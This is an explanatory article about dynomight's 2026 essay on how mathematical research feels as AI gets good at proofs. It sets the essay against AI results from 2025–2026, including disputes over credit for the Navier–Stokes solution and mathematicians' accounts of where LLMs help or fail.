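# Dynomight's essay "Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days"

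## What is the essay, and what had AI done in mathematics when it appeared?

*Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, by dynomight, is an essay about doing mathematical research while AI systems are becoming good at proofs. It appeared on LessWrong, an online forum mostly about AI and reasoning, on 27 October 2026 as a link to dynomight's blog. It has short numbered parts and takes about ten minutes to read.

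"Dynomight" is a pseudonym. In an earlier post, the blogger had a range of AI language models play chess against the program Stockfish, and only one played at all well. Hackaday, a site for hardware hobbyists, covered that post in *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024). In the essay, dynomight writes as someone who thinks up theorems and proves them, and calls the piece "a personal view from the trenches". Readers cannot look up a pseudonymous author's field or publications, so the essay's figures are best taken as one person's testimony about their own work.

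Dynomight has a hunch that people will later tell themselves it was obvious all along where things were going, and wrote the essay to leave "a little time capsule" of how confusing the moment felt. The date therefore matters more than it would for most essays. Twenty-four days after the essay appeared, a mathematician working with an AI system announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then the best-known open problem in mathematics.

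By 13 November the LessWrong post had a score of 185 and 24 comments, and the site had curated it. LessWrong members vote posts up or down, and the votes of long-standing, well-regarded members count for more, so the score is a weighted total and fewer than 185 people liked the post. Curation means that the site's moderators chose it as one of a small number of posts to recommend to everybody. The score and the curation are signs that a community much occupied with AI found the essay worth reading, but neither involves checking its claims.

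In the essay, dynomight claims that AI went from a toy in 2024 to something many mathematicians can hardly do without by early 2026. It makes dynomight about 50% more productive at "doing math", far less than its speed at single tasks would suggest. Dynomight also claims that adding AI to the old way of working cannot be the final arrangement, that people who want to understand the mathematics they produce can work a lot faster than now but only up to a limit, and that humans are not obsolete in mathematics, at least not yet.

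### Theorems, conjectures and proofs

A proof is an argument that establishes a statement from accepted assumptions by valid steps, and a theorem is a statement that has a proof. The standard example is Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors are therefore not on the list, so no finite list of primes is complete. This short argument covers every finite list at once, which a computer checking lists one at a time could never do.

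A conjecture is a mathematical statement that people believe to be true but have not yet proved. It becomes a theorem if somebody proves it, but it can also be disproved, often by finding a counterexample, a single case in which it fails. Several of the AI results below are disproofs.

The AI systems are large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on large amounts of text and answer in text. An LLM can write something that reads exactly like a proof but has a gap in its reasoning, which is why formal proofs matter so much here. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, with every definition and inference spelled out so completely that a computer can check each step. Lean rejects the whole proof if any step fails, however fluent the writing is.

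Lean does not check whether the writer translated the problem into Lean correctly, so it can certify a valid proof of the wrong statement. Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still have to check what the formal theorem states. This is much less work than reading the proof, since the statement of even a very hard problem may fill only a few lines.

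### From May to August 2026

Litt (2026) recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI models reached the equivalent of a gold medal in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In May 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture that professional mathematicians had failed to settle for eighty years.

This was the unit-distance conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns the largest number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart, and how fast that number grows with *n*. A suitably scaled square grid gives about *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n* pairs, where *c* is a constant. Because log log *n* increases without limit, but extremely slowly, the exponent falls slowly towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than the grid,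 and the disproof shows that some do. OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model on open research problems, as the company explained in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).

That announcement, on 1 August, was mainly about ten further results in high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, operator algebras and several other fields. Each settled a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. Hsiao (2026) reports in *OpenAI says next-generation model solved 10 longstanding math problems* that the results came from an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next model, and that several of the problems had seen little or no progress for at least a decade.

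The result that drew the most attention concerned sofic groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining its elements, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its combination table as closely as desired. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and nobody knew whether every countable group was sofic until Astra constructed one that is not. The Chinese technology press gave the fullest account of the circumstances. 新智元's *突发！OpenAI下一代AI攻克10项菲尔兹奖级难题* (2026) put the computing cost of all ten proofs at under $2,000, or about $200 each at OpenAI's public prices. It also quoted Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as conceding that the company had tried other hard problems and had not yet solved any of the Millennium Prize Problems.

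The Millennium problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, has offered a million dollars each since 2000. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved one. At the end of August 2026, informed people could still think that AI would stay well short of solving the rest. In *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, Schneier and Rafi (2026) granted that AI was producing stunning results at the level of PhD researchers, but judged the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Schneier reposted that essay on his blog on 28 August, eleven days before the second Millennium problem was solved.

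### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Nobody knew whether, under these equations, a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, a point at which some quantity such as the speed becomes infinite after a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI gave a proof that a singularity can form, together with a formal version in Lean.

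The Clay Institute poses the Navier-Stokes problem in four versions, and proving any one solves it. Two assert that smooth flows stay smooth, and two that they can break down. OpenAI's system proved both breakdown versions. In the argument, as summarised in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest moving. A vortex then spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster. The outside force limits the result, because the two smoothness versions concern a fluid with no such force. The proof therefore solves the problem as posed but leaves open whether an unforced flow can break down.

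The method was far more expensive than the cheap runs of the summer. OpenAI had the model work on all six remaining Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, though Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." It started with about 100 agents, copies of the model that each work through long tasks on their own, and increased to as many as 10,000 at once. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. The Navier–Stokes part used about 130 billion output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and millions of dollars' worth of computing. The agents had their solution after about 88 hours, and translating it into Lean took another 17.

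Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the result was massive but also controversial, because of a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems for almost a year. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) set out both sides' accounts. The pair had made heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They then heard rumours that OpenAI had learned something about their work, so they contacted the company and found that a team there was pursuing a similar approach. Buckmaster asked when that team had started, and was eventually told that OpenAI had sent its first prompt only in the past few days, after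 information about the pair's work had reached it.

In its own chronology, OpenAI wrote that it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been resolved, and that it launched its effort "inspired by these rumors". Both sides therefore accept that the pair started first and that word of their progress prompted OpenAI's effort. They differ over what else may have reached OpenAI. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. He wrote that the company told him the model did not look up user data, and that it did not answer when he asked again about training. He added that he was making no accusation.

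According to The Pioneer, OpenAI replied publicly that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. That leaves Buckmaster's question roughly as open as before, and outsiders have no way to answer it.

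There was also a quarrel about authorship. OpenAI offered to wait until Buckmaster had published, or to let him write the paper on its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because of his employer. The pair hurried out a version of their own results instead. OpenAI acknowledged their priority on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction, and said it would not claim the million dollars. Lean has checked the mathematics, so the dispute doesn't affect whether it is correct. But the episode does bear on how much the machines did alone, because knowing that a problem has just become solvable, and roughly which approach to take, is very useful to anyone deciding where to spend millions of dollars on computing.

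### The release of 6 October

Four weeks later OpenAI went from announcing single prominent results to releasing many at once. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) it published a large collection of results from the internal model it had used on Navier–Stokes. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the collection contained 722 papers in 372 groups, and the company had given the model about 4,000 problems.

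Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the collection within four days, and their paper, *On mass-produced math*, is the most useful early audit. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved, and says the model settled special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover roughly one in seventeen of the problems the model attempted, which is not a low rate for problems no mathematician had solved. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples and most of the rest establish general statements, which is some evidence against the suspicion that AI succeeds mainly by searching for odd cases. Leech and colleagues thought at least three of the results met the standard for a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

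It is unclear how far to trust the collection. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results, and at the time of the audit nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. Seventeen faults among several hundred results is a low count, but it is weak evidence about the majority of results that Lean had not fully checked, because four days is far too short a time for people to read 722 research papers. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much guidance the model had.

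Cost may be the best guide to how this would change ordinary research. OpenAI said the average result took about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the public can buy. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert the three hours into 1 million to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. Even if a typical result in the October release took 20 million tokens, the Navier–Stokes proof used more than six thousand times as much output.

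On 27 October, dynomight could have known that two Millennium problems had been solved, one of them by AI, and that several hundred lesser problems had been solved at a price a university department could pay. These AI results all came after the last row of the essay's table of how AI felt, which ends in "early 2026" with the words "holy god". The model behind the October results was still unreleased, so dynomight's estimate of a 50% gain in productivity presumably described the weaker tools that working mathematicians could use.

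### After the essay

The largest result came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Dynomight could not have taken it into account.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough *s* is the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … and can be extended to almost all complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function, apart from a well-understood series at the negative even numbers, has real part exactly 1/2. This is interesting because the zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. A smooth formula estimates how many primes there are up to a number *x*, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the formula's error is never much more than the square root of *x*. For instance, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion,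 and the formula misses by about 38,000, which is well under the square root of a trillion, a million. Mathematicians had seen this pattern hold wherever they looked, and had proved many theorems that assume it always does.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper, likely more than people had ever written in the language. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that they had run the code through several different proof checkers and that every step was valid. Because they used several checkers, a bug in one would not be enough to let a false proof through.

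No version of the Riemann proof exists for human readers. Alpöge tried to produce one but gave up after more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Romero concluded that we now know the hypothesis is true without knowing how or why. Four weeks earlier, dynomight had written that doing mathematics must at the very least involve understanding it. At that point, having a proof without understanding it was mostly a worry about the future, but the Riemann proof made it a reality for the field's most famous theorem.

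On the same Friday, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem stronger than OpenAI's, but other news overshadowed it. By 4 December, Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, listed the generalized Riemann hypothesis among the results AI had recently proved. The generalized version extends the original hypothesis about the zeta function to a family of related functions. These functions govern, among other things, how the primes divide between sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and 3, 7, 11, 15.

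## Did AI go from toy to necessity as fast as the essay says?

Part 1 of the essay is a short table of how AI felt at six successive times to somebody doing "real" math, by which dynomight presumably means research rather than homework. In 2024 LLMs were "toys", and in summer 2025 they were "interesting toys". In the three rows for autumn 2025, LLMs could sometimes do useful things early in the season, could do many by the middle, and could do a great many by the end. The entry for early 2026 is just "holy god". Below the table, dynomight adds that many people now consider AI "almost impossible to do without".

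The essay's table records feelings, which nobody can refute, but it also dates them, and it puts nearly all of the change into about six months, from September 2025 to February 2026. For 2025 the essay relies on memory, which is liable to produce the kind of tidy story dynomight wanted to forestall. That is a good reason to compare the table with what mathematicians wrote at the time.

### Before autumn 2025

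The first row seems about right. In 2024 only a few people were using AI for research mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). They had first tested machine-learning systems on problems with known answers, and were just moving on to new problems, such as finding the best arrangements of points on a grid in which no three form an isosceles triangle. Geordie Williamson, a mathematician in Australia, recalled that such work used to take serious engineering and was extremely difficult for anyone without a background in machine learning.

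The next row in the table is for summer 2025, but at least one careful observer found LLMs useful in between. In a comment that Willison (2025) reposted on 1 February, Daniel Litt, who works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto, wrote that a colleague's first answer to a hard question is often wrong, but that discussing it until you both reach a correct answer can be quicker than finding the point in a fifty-page paper. Litt thought OpenAI's model o3-mini-high was "orders of magnitude less useful" for this than an expert, but still useful in a similar way and knowledgeable about many more subjects. His comment appeared about seven months before the first row in which dynomight calls LLMs useful.

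A few people also had access to a better system, AlphaEvolve. Terence Tao of UCLA, a Fields medallist, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University worked on it with two mathematicians at Google DeepMind from January to late May 2025. It uses the LLM Gemini to write programs that search for solutions to a problem, and then improves the programs by a process modelled on evolution. The team tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but that the team, without expertise in many of the fields, needed a day or two for each.

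So AlphaEvolve was already more than a toy in the months before the point when dynomight says AIs were "interesting toys". But it was not open to the public, and the team did not publish its findings until November. It also suited problems that involve maximizing or minimizing some quantity, which much of mathematics does not. Someone trying to prove theorems with a public chatbot that spring could reasonably have seen no sign of this progress.

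### What the Olympiad showed

The row for summer 2025 coincides with the International Mathematical Olympiad where AI first reached the gold-medal standard. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result on 21 July in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Each contestant faces six very hard problems, and about 8% win gold. The new Gemini system solved five of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, up from 28 for the company's entry a year earlier, as Maginative reported.

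How the 2025 system worked matters more here than its seven extra points. The earlier entry needed the problems in a formal language, whereas the 2025 system read and wrote ordinary mathematical prose and finished within the contestants' time limit. Mathematicians think and write in that prose, so the new system was much closer to a tool they could use.

A model from OpenAI did equally well. Both models solved the five easier problems and failed on the sixth. Nearly every human contestant also failed on the sixth. Vatter noted in a September 2025 post, *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, that the models tied for 27th place with 46 students who had the same results, and that the students achieved them far more cheaply.

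Litt's reaction shows how a well-informed mathematician could be impressed by all this and still not expect much from it in research. In remarks that Willison (2025) quoted on 21 July, he called a gold medal "obviously immensely impressive" but said it obviously did not put an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly on the horizon. Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt suspected that the obstacles were much the same as in other jobs: AI systems could not keep track of enough material, plan far ahead or stay consistent for long, and it was unclear how to reward them in training or where to find enough data.

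He added that some or all of these obstacles might soon disappear. Sixteen months later, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The caution now looks dated, but Litt had claimed only that the contest gave no clear sign of such a proof. The phrase "interesting toys" fits these remarks well as a description of the mood among mathematicians who followed AI closely.

The Olympiad probably also affected the later rows by getting more mathematicians to try LLMs. Quanta Magazine calls that summer the tipping point, largely because people who had dismissed LLMs as too unreliable began to experiment with them. The AlphaEvolve team also found that they got better at prompting with practice (for example, encouraging phrases such as "You can do this" seemed to help). Someone who started using a tool in July and had learned to use it well by November would feel that AI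 was progressing rapidly even if the tool hadn't changed.

### Pixton's note of August 2025

That explanation cannot apply to everyone. By August 2025, Aaron Pixton, whose work includes algebraic geometry, had been experimenting with LLMs for three years and thought they kept getting better. That month, Pixton (2025) described exactly what they were good for in *Large Language Models in Math*. Because the note dates from that summer, it is better evidence of what LLMs could do then than anyone's recollection.

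Pixton found LLMs helpful for three chores. LLMs wrote code to test or draw examples, which sometimes saved half an hour on a program that Pixton would never use again. They also formatted documents and diagrams. The newest models were good at suggesting papers to read, even when it was hard to think of a keyword. Pixton once suspected that any finite connected network should have a natural space of polynomials attached to it, whose dimension is the number of spanning trees (the ways to keep just enough links to hold the network together). An LLM suggested a few papers, which included exactly what Pixton was looking for.

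The LLMs were close to useless for proofs. Any line of an LLM's proof might be wrong, whereas a person's proof usually has only a few doubtful places, and a reader can see where they are. Pixton gave the example of an LLM that split an argument into cases for odd and even whole numbers *n*. In the even case it wrote "Since *n*/2 is odd" without justification, although *n* might be 4, and this assumption made the problem trivial. Even the correct proofs used standard techniques in uncreative ways, so the best outcome was a dull argument that still needed very careful checking. Pixton had also seen mathematicians post LLM proofs on social media as impressive and then learn that they were bogus.

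Pixton's general rule was that LLMs help most where their output is easy to verify. It is easy to test code on a small example, but hard to check a proof in prose. This suggests a weakness in the table, which rates all uses on one scale. In August 2025, LLMs were already worth having for Pixton's coding and reading lists, but not yet even an interesting toy for theorems. Two people with identical tools could have filled in that row quite differently, depending on how much time they spent on each task.

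### Autumn 2025

At the end of September, Carbone (2025) took a similar view in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Large Language Models*. Carbone called LLMs "probabilistic pattern-matchers, not logical reasoning engines", but said they could assist with laborious tasks, write and debug code, check examples and help form conjectures. This is very close to dynomight's entry for early autumn.

The best evidence for the next row is a proof that Ernest Ryu of UCLA found in October with ChatGPT. Ryu works on optimization, which includes the problem of finding the lowest point of a function. The usual method is like walking downhill in fog. You find the steepest way down, take a step, and repeat, which can be very slow. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov proposed a variant in which each step also depends on the path so far, so a walker who has been taking big steps keeps taking them. This is faster, but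 the walker may overshoot, and for 42 years nobody could prove that the method always settles at the bottom instead of swinging back and forth around it.

Ryu had already tried the problem a few times without success. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but the steps before each error were often correct and sometimes interesting, so Ryu checked them, kept the good parts and put them into the next prompt. After about twelve hours over three days he had a proof for a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result. He told Quanta Magazine that it was good enough for a top optimization journal. Ryu has since joined OpenAI, which gives him a reason to tell the story favourably. Still, the problem was specific and had been open for decades, and he solved it within about a week.

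Pixton had objected that checking LLM proofs takes too much work, but Ryu did that checking and found it worthwhile. The models may have improved between August and October, but the two mathematicians also work on different subjects. Ryu had been impressed since the summer, when LLMs sometimes caught major errors in his lecture notes. In August, Pixton had found them useless for catching errors in papers, apart from typos and grammar mistakes.

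Litt offered an explanation in an interview published in January 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. He guessed that OpenAI had experts in optimization who had generated a lot of training data and guided the models, while in algebraic geometry and number theory the models were "just not that good". When asked to prove something in algebraic geometry, they mostly looked for it in the literature and perhaps added a step or two. Dynomight does not name a field, so it is unclear which of these experiences the table should resemble.

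Some of the autumn's discoveries didn't involve proofs. In October five mathematicians wanted to find the largest possible value of the *d*-invariant, which measures the complexity of the set of permutations lying between two given ones in a standard ordering. One of them, Jordan Ellenberg, asked a colleague at DeepMind to run AlphaEvolve on the question overnight, and it produced about fifty lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that when the number of objects being permuted was a power of two, such as 16, the code shrank to about five lines. By studying the short version, the group discovered that these sets of permutations have the structure of high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for. Williamson thinks mathematicians had overlooked this structure for fifty years.

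Williamson, another of the five, said that with LLMs he could do an experiment in twenty minutes that two years earlier would have taken two weeks, though most such experiments fail. People notice a change like that at once, well before it leads to any theorem.

The Erdős problems gave the public its clearest view of the autumn's progress. A website lists 1,179 conjectures by Paul Erdős, which range from minor curiosities to central questions. By early 2026 LLMs had helped to solve some of them, and Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes what AI recently solved as "minor longstanding problems". A problem can stay open for decades because it is hard, or because hardly anyone has tried it. Litt's 2026 slides, *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, list the Erdős problems as an example of a vast increase in "semi-expert attention"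 and of "last-mile" results. Tao similarly told Quanta Magazine that AI was good at searching long lists for easy problems, and warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

So there is decent support for useful help in mid autumn, but it is more doubtful that AI helped "a *lot*" in late autumn. Litt's Epoch AI interview probably dates from about then, since he mentions counting papers that appeared in September and October. Of a dozen or so that mentioned the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, all but one were nonsense, and he thought LLMs had written them. He said that whenever he considered an open problem he first asked the models for ideas, and that the ideas were almost always nonsense. The models had become better than Google Scholar at some literature searches, but he doubted that this raised productivity by more than a percent or two.

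Litt also suspected that many people were misreporting how much AI helped them, because a new tool is fun and few had tried to test it rigorously. The same doubt applies to dynomight's table. Dynomight may still be right, but Litt, a mathematician who was using the models all the time, saw only a marginal gain in the same season that the table has AI doing "a *lot*".

### First Proof and Litt's lost bet

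For a challenge called First Proof in February 2026, mathematicians set ten research-level questions from various fields and gave entrants one week to have their AI models answer them. They chose questions that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. This mattered because, until 2025, much of AI's apparent power in mathematics had come from finding forgotten proofs in obscure references.

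Quanta Magazine reports that the models solved more than half of the ten problems "with varying levels of autonomy". The total combines the work of different entrants, some of whom helped their models more than others, so it is not the score of any one system working alone. The organisers also supplied the questions, and finding a question worth asking is a large part of research. Even so, the problems were of the kind professionals work on, they came from several fields, and the models had little chance of having seen the answers. The magazine compares the Olympiad to AI's entry into an ambitious college mathematics programme, and First Proof, seven months later, arguably to finishing graduate school.

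That month Litt published an essay called *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, in which he revisited a bet he had made in March 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. Besiroglu bet that by 2030 AI would be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts, which they put at about $100,000 a paper. Litt bet against it at odds of three to one, so he was giving AI about a 25% chance. In the passage that Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduces, he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." In a blog post on the First Proof results, he also wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer".

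Litt's change of mind is the strongest evidence for dynomight's last row, because he was known for pushing back against hype and had put his earlier view on record. In the Epoch AI interview, he still put his chance of losing at about 25%, or a little higher, and predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem on its own in the next ten years. Since he later expected to lose, his estimate must have risen above 50%, roughly doubling in a few months.

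But Litt described a less abrupt change. He wrote that he had slowly revised his timelines over the past year, and that much of his essay did not differ factually from what he had written before. A belief can change gradually but seem to flip when it crosses the halfway mark, because the person then has to say something different. Perhaps dynomight's "holy god" also followed months of small improvements, though dynomight was describing what AI was like to work with, whereas Litt was forecasting what it would do by itself by 2030.

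Like Litt, a Quanta Magazine reporter became less doubtful that winter. The reporter began work on a feature about AI and mathematics in autumn 2025, expecting a few niche uses, and was surprised by what they found over the following months. They thought fundamental change "had not yet arrived" but no longer seemed remote. The table's timing therefore holds up fairly well at both ends. Its three steps through the autumn look too neat, since AI's usefulness in those months depended heavily on the person, the field and the task.

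### Daily use and famous results

Dynomight's "holy god" reaction came before any of the results that made AI mathematics famous. As late as April 2026, Quanta Magazine wrote that no single new result was a "world-beating breakthrough". The magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* treats the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which came on 20 May, as the first historically significant result. A reader who knows AI mathematics from the news might suspect dynomight of dating the excitement a few months too early.

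A simpler explanation is that the table shows how useful AI was to one person, while the famous results show the hardest problem any AI system had solved, and these need not change at the same time. A famous result takes only one success, possibly after many failures and with a model that nobody outside the company can use, as in the unit-distance case. Daily usefulness depends on whether an available model can handle ordinary jobs often enough, and whether its user can easily spot the failures.

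Litt told Epoch AI that just trying the first obvious idea for a construction can take a busy mathematician several days, so many idle questions never get even that much attention. A model that can quickly make that first attempt is valuable even if it is worse at mathematics than the median professional.

Conversely, a spectacular proof in one field may make no difference to the everyday work of mathematicians in another. In August 2026, when the unit-distance result was already known, Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, reported using LLMs fairly often but estimated that they sped up research by no more than about 15%.

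The remaining claim is that many people now find AI almost impossible to do without. This is plausibly true of Gómez-Serrano, who estimated in spring 2026 that he spent about two-thirds of his time using AI. But Dynomight does not say how many people it applies to, and a few interviews are not enough to tell. A tool can also be hard to give up without bringing a large gain. Litt asked older mathematicians about the arrival of Google, which few of them would now want to work without. They generally agreed that it had made mathematics more productive, but the effect is hard to see even when one looks for it.

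## Which parts of mathematical research does AI do well, and which badly?

Dynomight breaks "doing math" into steps: coming up with ideas for theorems, trying to prove them, writing things down, and reorganizing everything to make it clearer. Dynomight writes that AI is good at some parts of this "but still pretty bad at others". Dynomight opens Part 5 by claiming that humans are not obsolete for mathematics, then immediately adds, "Not yet."

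During 2026, several mathematicians described using AI at particular stages of their own work. They agree more about how well it does at each stage than about how much it helps overall. The dates of their reports matter, because a model that failed in April may have had a much better successor by October.

### Searching the literature and computing examples

LLMs are good at finding papers, mainly because they can search by meaning. A mathematician who doesn't know what specialists in another area call an idea can describe it instead. In August 2026 Pixton thought this was often a better way into an unfamiliar area than searching for keywords. On 30 August, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin (2026) wrote in *Care for a little more AI?* that the best models have encyclopedic knowledge of his field and its neighbours, while he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. Another Fields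 medallist, Freedman (2026), wrote in *Mathematicians* on 14 November, after Dynomight's essay, that colleagues should let AI teach them everything it can about a problem before they look for an angle of their own.

LLMs are less reliable at explaining what a paper contains. Pixton considers reading LLM summaries of papers "one of the most dangerous things you can do", because the reader may miss critical hypotheses or misunderstand the whole setting. For instance, a theorem about finite groups may be false for infinite ones, so someone who reads a summary that omits the word "finite" could apply the theorem where it fails. Pixton would rather skim the introduction. Finding a relevant paper now takes little effort, but a person still has to read it and follow up its citations.

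The reports are most uniformly positive about computing examples. Pixton tells a coding agent in ordinary language what to compute and gets the result in a fraction of the time it would take to write the program. The result needs a sanity check, but no more than Pixton's own code would.

Litt describes a larger case in his slides from April 2026. Mathematicians had been finding geometric structures called crest variations by a slow process that he calls "artisanal". Over the winter break he had OpenAI's Codex write tools to search for them, and found thousands of essentially different examples, which were very useful for forming conjectures. Six months earlier, he would barely have considered trying. The code was extremely poor, but that matters less here than it would in a proof, because a wrong example can at worst suggest a false conjecture that nobody then manages to prove. Litt still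 had to know what to search for and how to interpret the results.

### Finding counterexamples

For nearly all of the most famous problems AI had settled by August 2026, it produced an example or a counterexample. Timothy Gowers (2026), a Fields medallist who works in combinatorics, examined this pattern on 12 August in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He noted that LLMs can also prove difficult general statements, but that the strongest of these results were mostly less impressive than the strongest counterexamples. His examples of the pattern include the unit-distance conjecture, the non-sofic group and the Jacobian conjecture.

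That conjecture concerns maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. A counterexample is a map that meets the condition but sends two different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. Given the formulas and the two points, checking them is routine algebra. As Schneier and Rafi observed that month, the difficult part was finding the map among many possibilities.

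Gowers doubts that LLMs are especially good at statements of the form "there exists". Ordinary proofs also require finding things, such as a stronger statement that makes an argument by induction work. He suggests that LLMs do well because they can draw on a lot of mathematics and work fast enough to make many failed attempts. They should therefore do well wherever the best method is to try lots of ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works.

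The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Experts who were amazed by an AI solution often decided, on closer inspection, that a suitable specialist could have found it quite easily with the right small hint. Castelvecchi (2026) had similarly reported in May, in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, that AI systems were mostly rehashing techniques from the existing literature.

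LLMs seem weaker at searches that depend on what Gowers calls a "nose" for whether the search is making progress. For example, one way to look for a counterexample is to start with a guess that will almost certainly fail, work out why it fails, and use the answer to make a better guess. If each step offers ten plausible continuations and the solution is twelve steps away, there are a trillion paths. Someone who can reject all but two continuations at each step has only about four thousand to consider.

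When Gowers discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, its replies often ended with a claim to have reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded very promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. A person's main task at this stage is to recognize a dead end. Gowers expected LLMs to learn to do this too, probably quite soon, but thought it might be harder than some of the earlier hurdles.

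Litt and Josh Lam found a counterexample that shows how people and machines can divide the work. In 2022, the mathematician Belkale asked whether a standard operation can always shrink certain collections of unitary matrices to collections of smaller ones. Litt and Lam used existing theory to restate the question in a form that a computer could search. The search looked for cases in which two dimensions were equal. This equality did not guarantee a genuine example, so the candidates needed a further test. Litt could have written code for the test, but he asked ChatGPT 5.4 Pro instead. The answer to Belkale's question is no, and the counterexample uses 16-by-16 matrices.

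### Proving lemmas

A lemma is a smaller statement that a mathematician proves on the way to a theorem. LLMs ought to be useful for proving lemmas, since these are usually precise and limited in scope. The questions in First Proof were lemmas from the organisers' unpublished papers. Five of the ten proofs by OpenAI's model appeared to be correct, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

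Litt's slides give an example of such help from a paper he wrote with two co-authors. The paper involves cubic threefolds, which are three-dimensional shapes defined by an equation of degree three. The straight lines inside such a shape form a surface of their own, and Litt and his co-authors wanted to know the rank of a certain map attached to that surface. The rank is roughly the number of independent outputs the map can produce. They could prove that it was either 50 or 51, the largest possible value.

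As of April 2026, no LLM could determine the rank unaided. With some guidance, ChatGPT 5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 could do the computation showing that the rank is at least 50. Showing that it is at most 50 was harder, because that required explaining why the map falls short of the maximum. The authors had tried for an hour or two without success. Then some computed examples suggested that a special type of line on the threefold accounts for the missing dimension. Litt asked Google's Gemini Deep Think to prove or disprove this conjecture, and it produced an essentially correct argument that combined several obscure facts about cubic threefolds.

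Litt calls this use of LLMs a "luxury good". The paper did not need the sharper result, but the question was natural, and without an LLM the authors might have left it alone. They did substantial work themselves, especially in finding the right geometric explanation, which Litt thought existing tools could not do on their own. Their many other attempts to improve results in the same paper failed, producing dozens of pages of incorrect arguments that were "difficult and unpleasant to sort through".

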